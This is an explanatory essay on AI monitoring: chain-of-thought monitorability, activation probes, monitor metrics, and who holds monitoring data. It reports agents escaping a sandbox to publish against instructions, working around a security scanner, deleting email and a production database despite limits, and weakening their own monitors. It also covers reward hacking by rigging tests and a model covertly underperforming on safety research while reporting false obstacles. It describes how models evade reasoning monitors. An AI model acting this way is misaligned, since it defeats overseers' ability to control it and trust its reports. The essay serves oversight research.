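# AI monitoring: whether it keeps AI systems under human control, and who gains from holding it

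## The parts of AI monitoring and the two questions it raises

AI monitoring is the practice of watching what an artificial intelligence system writes, does and computes, so that people can step in when it goes wrong. AI companies monitor their own models and the customers who use them, and both companies and governments now propose monitoring as a main way of keeping AI under human control. Monitoring has become more pressing with the spread of *agents*, AI systems that act on a user's behalf by searching files, writing and running code, using login details and contacting outside services. A chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent's mistake may already have changed something in the world before anyone reads about it.

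OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from testing a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI set the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to open a *pull request* (a public proposal to change shared code) on the website GitHub. The model was running in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that kept it from reaching GitHub. It took an hour to find a way out and then submitted its result there. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one produced by a model from OpenAI's rival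 Anthropic.

The harm was small, since a company lost only the choice of when to publish a training trick. But the behaviour was not a one-off. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports on an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in ordinary work may be quite different.

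### From the record to the stop

Somebody at OpenAI could prevent that post only if every step in a sequence worked. A record of the agent's work had to exist, and something had to read it and raise an alert. A person then had to understand the alert, have the authority and a working means to halt the run, and halt it before the post went out.

Engineers call the full record of one AI task a *trajectory*: the instructions, the reasoning, the tool calls (the agent's uses of other software) and the results. Here it would include the Slack-only instruction, the hour of attempts on the sandbox and the pull request. Part of a trajectory is the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes for itself while working on an answer or action. It can be surprisingly frank. In another incident that OpenAI describes, a security scanner blocked a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions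 to a problem. The model wrote, both to its user and in its reasoning, that its next steps were a way around the scanner. How far people can rely on such frankness is a question of *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from the material available to it.

The text may also leave out what matters. *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. One of its tools is the *activation probe*, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal numbers whether a property such as deception is present. In the speedrun case, interpretability might help show whether the model still represented the Slack-only instruction when it opened the pull request. It may not have, since OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

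A *monitor* is a person or program that reads an AI system's behaviour and raises an alert when it sees something wrong. Many safety controls look at one action at a time, and OpenAI concluded that this no longer suffices for long tasks, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads somewhere nobody would approve. Opening a pull request is an ordinary thing for a coding agent to do. Only an instruction from the start of the task made it wrong. Four measures describe how well a monitor does its job:

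- *Coverage* is the share of an AI system's activity that any monitor reads. Had OpenAI monitored its customers' sessions and left its internal tests unread, the speedrun would have fallen outside it.
- *Recall* is the share of real misbehaviour that a monitor catches. The unauthorised pull request counts as one case caught or one case missed.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a monitor wrongly flags, for instance an agent that posts to GitHub because its user asked for exactly that.
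- *Precision* is the share of alerts that turn out to be real misbehaviour. If agents rarely make unauthorised posts, most alerts about posting can be false even when the false-positive rate is low.

These measures trade off against each other. After the incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it unfolds. The company then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but the test was small, OpenAI ran it itself and gave no recall figure, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. The severity judgement is also somewhat doubtful, because the misses rated low in severity include a command that would have ended every process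 the model had permission to end on its machine, had the command not timed out. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor conservative, at the risk of more false alarms, and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

An *intervention* is blocking, pausing, correcting or shutting down a system after an alert. In the speedrun case, OpenAI intervened by closing the pull request and later pausing the model. Even a person who immediately sees and understands a problem may be unable to intervene. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her own email and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. It started deleting emails without waiting. By her account, as retold by SmarterArticles, she used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to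 the computer that was running it.

Monitoring can also detect harm too late to prevent it. *Detection lag* is the time between an AI system's harmful act and the moment the people responsible for the system learn of it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software handles bookings for car rental companies. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent was on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It then deleted a storage volume that held the live data and the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the cloud provider's system did not require confirmation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies could not find the records of people who had come to collect their cars. When asked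 afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list may or may not describe what caused the deletion, and it came too late to help.

OpenAI gives no exact lag for the speedrun, but even a lag of zero would have been too late, because the post was public as soon as it appeared. A monitor could have caught the attempt in the hour before, while the agent was working on the sandbox. OpenAI's later design takes account of this by letting the monitor pause the session before it alerts the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. If the user responds slowly, the agent loses some working time, which is much less harmful than a leaked result or a missing database.

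### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, saw the timing problem long before such agents existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it only after the machine had finished, when criticism no longer helps. He was writing about programs that learned to play checkers and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He thought this ability already put even these modest programs outside their makers' completely effective control.

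Wiener compared the difficulty to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have sound muscles, but he cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator who has an off switch but no timely information is in a similar state, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener thought this could be as disabling as paralysis. Of the two cases from 2026, Yue's is closer to paralysis, since she knew everything she needed to know but could not act, while the PocketOS case is closer to ataxia, since nobody there had any information to act on until the database was gone.

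Wiener credited the older fear that machines might come to dominate people to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler. He added an explanation of how this could happen, which is that people and machines work on different time scales, so a machine can slip out of control by being fast, even if it is neither smarter than its operator nor hostile to him. This seems to be the first clear statement of the control question in its current form. Wiener also gave the alternative to intervening. If people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Researchers now call the work of getting that purpose right *alignment*, and the less people can rely on it, the more they have to rely on monitoring.

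Unlike in 1960, programs can now do much of the monitoring at machine speed. That helps with speed, but it moves part of the problem to the monitoring program, which people must also be able to trust. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* covers an October 2026 disclosure that agents doing routine coding work had weakened parts of the system built to detect their misbehaviour.

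So the first question about AI monitoring is whether watching allows people to intervene in time.

### Three things called transparency

Monitoring makes things visible, and it is natural to praise it as transparency. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, call transparency "a nebulous concept", and in this field the vagueness causes real confusion, because the one word covers three relations between different parties:

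- The AI system is transparent to its operator when OpenAI can read its agent's trajectory.
- The company is transparent to outsiders when regulators, researchers and the public can learn what its systems did and how it responded.
- Users are transparent to whoever reads the records, because a trajectory contains what the user asked for and often the user's files as well.

A company can monitor its AI systems much more closely without telling the public any more about itself. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that recent events had added urgency to its work on monitoring "across all stages of the training process". By contrast, disclosure to outsiders has not steadily increased. Wan and colleagues score AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, and the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell back to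 about 40 in 2025.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition of the index was the first to change the scoring criteria, so some of the 18-point fall may reflect harder questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also records a decline, but it appears to rest on the same index and so adds little. Better evidence comes from companies that stopped publishing information they had previously published. In 2024, for example, the developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used in training, but in 2025 it left both out. The index also predates the monitoring work of 2026, so it cannot show whether disclosure has kept falling since.

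Still, the scores suggest that openness doesn't come about by itself. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Wan and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how much each company cares about transparency. Companies disclose especially little about how people use their models after release, which is the information that monitoring for misuse collects. OpenAI's account of its own agents is a useful disclosure. But although the pull request was already public, outsiders know about the model and the security scanner only because OpenAI chose to tell them.

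Users tend to become more exposed as the operator sees more of the system, because monitors improve by reading more material over a longer period. OpenAI moved from checking single actions to checking whole trajectories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved from single exchanges to records that span many of them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a program that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Starting with its model Fable 5, Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Automated systems assess them, and a safety investigation or a legal duty can extend the period. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under this policy in November 2026.

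The link is not inevitable, though. Anthropic has begun to offer business customers an arrangement that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls and sends the alerts to the customer's own staff. OpenAI is testing a system that would detect patterns of misuse and send the company only a narrow safety signal, without the company retaining the customer's data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both are offers to businesses, and neither was a finished, widely available product when its maker announced it. Still, they show that somebody decides how much users must reveal, and that customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate it. One industry body that worked on Anthropic's design wanted to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what the automated review can access and "under what conditions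 a human is ever permitted to look".

Those questions are about the *holder of the monitoring*, meaning whoever can read the records, set the rules for alerts and order an intervention. In the speedrun case, OpenAI could do all three, and it was observing its own staff. The same powers reach much further when a company monitors its customers' use of AI, or a government monitors its citizens' use. The second question is therefore what the holder gains over other people.

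Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A log that reaches a human ten seconds after an agent has deleted a database comes too late to save it, but whoever holds the log can still learn what the firm was building, for whom and with what difficulties, even a month later. A monitor that is too slow to control anything can therefore still reveal a great deal about people. A system like the one OpenAI is testing may do the opposite, catching misuse while revealing almost nothing else to the company about its customers.

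## Reading a model's written reasoning and actions

No staff could read everything that thousands of agents write, so developers give most of the reading to a second language model. This monitor receives all or part of a trajectory, with written instructions on what to look for, such as cheating on a test or working around a security control. It returns a judgement, often a score for how suspicious the trajectory looks, and the operator sets the threshold for an alert. A low threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more harmless work.

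The result depends heavily on what the monitor may read. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its September 2026 flagship model, compares three kinds of monitor. An action-only monitor sees the inputs, the outputs, and the tool calls with their results. A second kind sees the inputs and the chain of thought but none of the actions. A full-context monitor sees all of this and is the kind OpenAI uses on Astra in practice. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reprints these definitions.

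Reading a model's reasoning helps because actions are often ambiguous. An agent that edits a test file may be fixing a faulty test or rigging it, and the edit can look the same either way, but the reasoning may reveal the purpose. Reasoning also tends to come before the action, so a monitor that reads it has some chance of raising an alarm before the harm occurs. A log of the PocketOS deletion could only have shown the deletion after it happened.

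An OpenAI experiment from early 2025 measured the advantage (Baker et al., 2025, *CoT Monitoring*). It used a reasoning model in training on programming tasks, where the model earned a reward when its code passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to collect the reward without writing working code, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, look for the two cheats. It caught about 60% of them when it read only the actions, and about 95%, at similar precision, when it read the reasoning.

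The experiment involved only two cheats, and the researchers already knew what to look for. But it showed that a weaker model can usefully monitor a stronger one, which matters if developers are to monitor systems more capable than any they trust.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor in training, penalising the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Mild pressure produced agents that were both more capable and better behaved. Under too much pressure, the models learned to keep their intentions out of the chain of thought while still cheating at a significant rate. This makes sense, because a model that hides its cheating avoids the penalty and still gets the reward for passing the tests. Since such hiding is hard to detect, Baker and colleagues suggested that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning and accept a somewhat worse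 model, a loss they called a *monitorability tax*.

### Why a model writes its reasoning down

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in an upper layer cannot travel back down to a lower one, so the number of layers limits how many steps, each depending on the last, the model can take before it produces a token. Once the model has written an intermediate result, however, that text enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so it can serve as working memory. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers can write out each partial product and build on it.

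*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) builds a case for oversight on this fact. The position paper has 41 authors, some from competing AI companies, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. It distinguishes between a model that has to reason in text and one that only tends to. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, at least some of the relevant reasoning must appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. If the model can do the task without writing, it may write down its reasoning only out of a habit picked up in training, which further training can change.

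The chain of thought should be more informative about long, difficult schemes than about simple harmful acts. An agent can delete a database with one command, without writing out a plan. More capable models can do more without written reasoning, so they can also carry out more complex harmful acts without a written plan.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may not be incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the chain of thought to the notebook of somebody plotting a revolution, which may be very useful to its owner even if it contains only train times. This seems logically right to me, but how much it matters depends on how often real misbehaviour requires reasoning that is recognisably about the misbehaviour.

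Before reasoning models, chatbots wrote out their reasoning when a user told them to think step by step. Korbak and colleagues point out that this text was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the chatbots wrote. Reasoning models learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not reward the model for making its reasoning look good.

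Korbak and colleagues did not expect this to last by itself. They identified four developments that could end it:

- Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could let the reasoning drift away from readable language, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not a person can follow the steps.
- Developers could train on the chain of thought directly, to make it safer-looking, shorter or more pleasant to read.
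- Training on the final answers could spill over into the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
- New architectures could let models reason at length in internal numbers, which would remove the need to write.

The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing how to train. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote it. In Europe, such reports now go to the EU's AI Office under a code of practice, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

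### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the most detailed set of tests so far, with 13 evaluations across 24 test environments and three basic designs. In an *intervention* test, researchers change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can find the reason for the changed behaviour. A *process* test uses problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify which route the model took. In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor has to predict something the researchers can verify independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

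Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these tests, score the results with a measure called g-mean². It multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour and clears 80% of the harmless work scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything has perfect recall but clears nothing, so it scores zero. The measure doesn't account for how common misbehaviour is, so a monitor can score high and still have very low precision. If one task in a thousand involves misbehaviour, a monitor that catches 95% of it and wrongly flags 5% of the other tasks scores about 0.90, yet about 98 of every 100 alerts are false.

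Intervention tests can also mislead because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer by chance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and take the difference in how often the behaviour occurs as the effect. They originally kept every problem with a positive difference. But when the true effect is zero, about half of the noisy estimates still come out above zero, and the monitor is then marked down for missing an influence that never existed. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and scores the monitor only on the other 40%. This removed an apparent collapse in the monitorability score on one test of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The model had stopped sandbagging, so there was nothing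 to detect. For this reason, I would treat small changes in any monitorability score with some suspicion.

The results from December 2025 were fairly encouraging. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and outputs, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Across two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

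Model size was more of a problem for monitoring. OpenAI compared models of equal capability from a family whose initial training varied about a hundredfold in computation. A larger model does more computation for every token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that it could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, making the system considerably easier to monitor but slightly less capable. This is again a monitorability tax, though here it includes the expense of extra computing as well as the lost capability. OpenAI trained each model only once, however, and one was visibly off the trend.

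### What models leave out

A model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and OpenAI has chosen not to aim for complete faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply this step can still follow the reasoning. Omissions matter when the monitor cannot fill them in, especially when the model leaves out a motive.

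Such omissions can be common. OpenAI based its intervention tests partly on a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That rate comes from one old model in an artificial situation, so it can't be assumed to hold for agents in use today. But monitorability was also very low on one test in OpenAI's own suite, Scruples, which examines whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is adjusting its answer to please the user.

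How well monitors do seems to depend heavily on the kind of influence on the model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. This fits the argument about hard tasks, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without any work, while a condition that changes the whole calculation has to show up somewhere in it.

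Asking a model follow-up questions can recover some of the information missing from its original reasoning. OpenAI asked its models, for example, whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought that each question produced. Detection improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply. The new reasoning therefore revealed more than the replies did, which is a good argument for reading it. Follow-up questions are of limited use for control, however, because they come after the model has acted.

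### Grading the reasoning by accident

After Baker and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI made it a goal not to grade chains of thought in reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded them. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* presents OpenAI's analysis of the incidents, which did not affect GPT-5.5. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability.

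*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a later outside assessment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Discussions with OpenAI staff informed the review, so it checks the company's reasoning more than its data.

Anthropic had a similar accident. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that this may be one reason Claude models used to have much more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models did. That is a guess with little support, since the two companies train their models differently in many other ways. The accidents do show that a policy against grading the reasoning works only if the software carries it out correctly. A developer can damage monitorability without meaning to, and may learn of it only after training.

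### The drop with GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026 there was still a good argument that models could not manipulate their reasoning even if they had a motive to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* measured *controllability*, which is how often a model succeeds when told to change the way its chain of thought reads. Low scores are good for monitoring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning lowered controllability.

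Six months later the picture had changed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 13,000 tasks of this sort. The following figures are for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Share of attempts in which it controlled its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

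A model that can control its written reasoning may never use that ability against a monitor. But Astra also scored worse than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that if later models decline similarly, the company would soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current monitors.

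The loss is uneven. In ordinary conditions Astra writes less, which leaves less evidence, but on some tests it remained about as monitorable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave it a reason to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded monitors that read only the chain of thought. Monitors that read both reasoning and actions still worked reliably, according to Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, who was then at OpenAI. When OpenAI had Astra solve difficult mathematical side tasks in secret, a full-context monitor looking for such tasks detected them every time. This directly supports the theory that hard reasoning has to go through the text.

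The monitors are worst at detecting sandbagging, because a model that deliberately does poorly may take no suspicious action and need no elaborate plan. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

Something similar then happened in real work. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report by OpenAI researchers. They noticed that, on safety research, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. To test this, they built matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when OpenAI presented a task as work on AI capabilities, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. In most of the original sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision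 to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as dubious but avoided refusing openly. Even if he is right, a monitor reading the reasoning would usually have missed the problem. People found it because they knew what good work on those tasks looked like.

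Weaker monitoring also makes other safety evidence harder to interpret. Financial Express notes that Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but the flags come from monitors that read the chain of thought, and a model that reveals less there could produce fewer flags without behaving any better. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises this objection to the system card, which uses the monitoring of Astra's reasoning as evidence of good alignment while also reporting that such monitoring has become less dependable. I think the objection is right that fewer flags alone don't show better behaviour, but it doesn't apply to tests that check behaviour independently.

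People still disagree about why monitorability fell so far. Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture. The essay accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large to fit the trend. It also points out that Astra uses a small amount of *recurrent depth*, a design that allows more unwritten reasoning by passing information through some layers repeatedly. OpenAI considers its effect minimal. The essay adds that training data may now contain many descriptions of companies reading their models' thoughts.

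The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the longest mathematical problems a model can solve without writing any reasoning, with length defined as the time a human would need. Astra reached about 30 minutes, while the essay's author would have expected five to nine from its general ability. If that figure holds up, the range of tasks Astra can do without leaving a written trace has grown greatly. But the institute warned that Astra could have seen some of the problems in training and that its staff had little time for the tests.

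### Perplexity and the chances of keeping reasoning readable

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Better base models and some architectural changes improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls these proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The finding on reinforcement learning is the opposite of the one in March, which suggests that the effect depends on the training run and that neither result is a sound basis for broad predictions.

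By a better base model, OpenAI means one with lower *perplexity*. A base model is what comes out of the first and largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. For each token in a test text, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity:

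log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero, but no one can fully predict real text.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki disclosed figures measured on internal OpenAI code held out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. The scores matter here because a base model that predicts better can work out more before it writes anything down, though they don't directly measure how readable a model's reasoning is.

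Perplexity is a rough forecast of monitorability. It does not reflect anything that happens after the first phase of training, and Pachocki himself notes that learning to reason in text greatly increases capability but leaves perplexity unchanged. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the published figures barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's models improved enormously. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly, at 0.819, only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data.

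Developers can plausibly keep a model's reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra phase of training that rewards a chain of thought for having high *mutual information* with the model's output, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The method needs no monitor, so it does not teach the model to satisfy one. The researchers deliberately damaged the monitorability of three models in different ways, including by training against a monitor, and the method improved it in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from undamaged models.

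This counters the claim that lost monitorability can never come back. It is unclear whether it would work on a model like Astra, and a chain of thought could let readers predict what a model will do without showing them why. Developers can also avoid rewarding or penalizing the reasoning in training, avoid architectures that let a model reason without writing, and use smaller models that reason for longer. Each of these options reduces capability or costs money, and a company may fall behind if it adopts them and its competitors don't.

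For now, chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring is losing reliability faster than developers are restoring it. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", although OpenAI depends on it heavily and used it to investigate its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. In some tests, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, Inc. Russia reports from the November study that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. I expect reading the chain of thought to remain useful for long and difficult tasks, but to become weaker evidence each year that a model has no hidden reason for what it does.

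Pachocki argues for slowing down. He expects another set of major new capabilities, and further losses in the main ways of checking a model's alignment, once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go on, for example with a working successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

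## Reading a model's internal activity

A model can leave a motive out of its written reasoning, but if the motive changes what the model does, it must be present in some form in the model's internal computation. This makes the computation the natural place to look for a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. However, the computation is hard to interpret because it consists of numbers that no one chose or labelled.

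When a transformer processes a token, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, to the next. A single activation rarely matches a concept a person could name. But the whole list varies with the content in fairly regular ways, so requests for help with a weapon tend to produce different activations from requests for help with a bicycle.

### How a probe works

A *linear probe* makes use of this regularity. The developer collects example texts, labels each one (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), runs them through the model and saves the activations, written h. A fitting procedure then looks for a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a single extra number b, called the bias. It adjusts them until the following score comes out near 1 for the harmful examples and near 0 for the others:

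score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and the fitting gave w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A new text that produces h = (2, 1) gives 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a score of about 0.82. Another text produces h = (0.5, 2), which gives −1.75 and a score of about 0.15. With an alert threshold of 0.5, only the first text triggers an alert. The probe draws a straight line across the plane of possible activations and measures how far each text falls to one side of it. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations.

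This takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed h to write its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as the monitor takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. A developer can therefore score every token of every conversation while the model is still writing.

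A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of labelled examples it is trained on, which may not be what the developer intended. If the harmful examples happened to be blunt and the harmless ones polite, the probe may have learned to detect bluntness. Even an accurate probe shows only that the model's activations contain some information, which the model may not be using.

### Probes in production

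Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probes for their commercial models. Anthropic's system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, a second language model scores the text too. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a design in which a language model read everything. The system therefore rarely interrupts users, but these figures don't measure how much real misuse it catches. The evidence on that comes from paid attackers, who spent an estimated 1,736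 hours on the system and found one serious weakness. None found a method that worked on all eight test questions.

The probe and the second model work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attack attempts agreed less than those of two language-model classifiers, though all were trained on the same kind of data.

Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them on short prompts and then tested them on unfamiliar material, including prompts that buried an attack request in enormous amounts of ordinary code. They also had a language model disguise attack requests inside stories. Four of the monitors they compared show how much the design matters:

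| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring single tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a short request hardly changes that average. Taking the highest single score fixes this but produces a false alarm on most long prompts, since some token will look suspicious. The ten-token window is a good compromise. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that none of the designs deals well with a determined attacker.

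They also tried using the language model only when the probe was unsure, about 8% of the time. This gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

### Probes for deception

Both of these systems look for misuse by customers. Catching a model that deceives its own developer is harder, partly because the developer must know which examples are deceptive to label them. Researchers often get around this by telling a model to be honest in one set of examples and dishonest in another.

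In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of these instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well such probes performed. Existing probes also flagged answers that were not deceptive. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032. Picking the best probe for each kind could have raised it by 0.108, but they calculated this figure after seeing the results. In practice, a developer would have to guess in advance how the model is likely to deceive.

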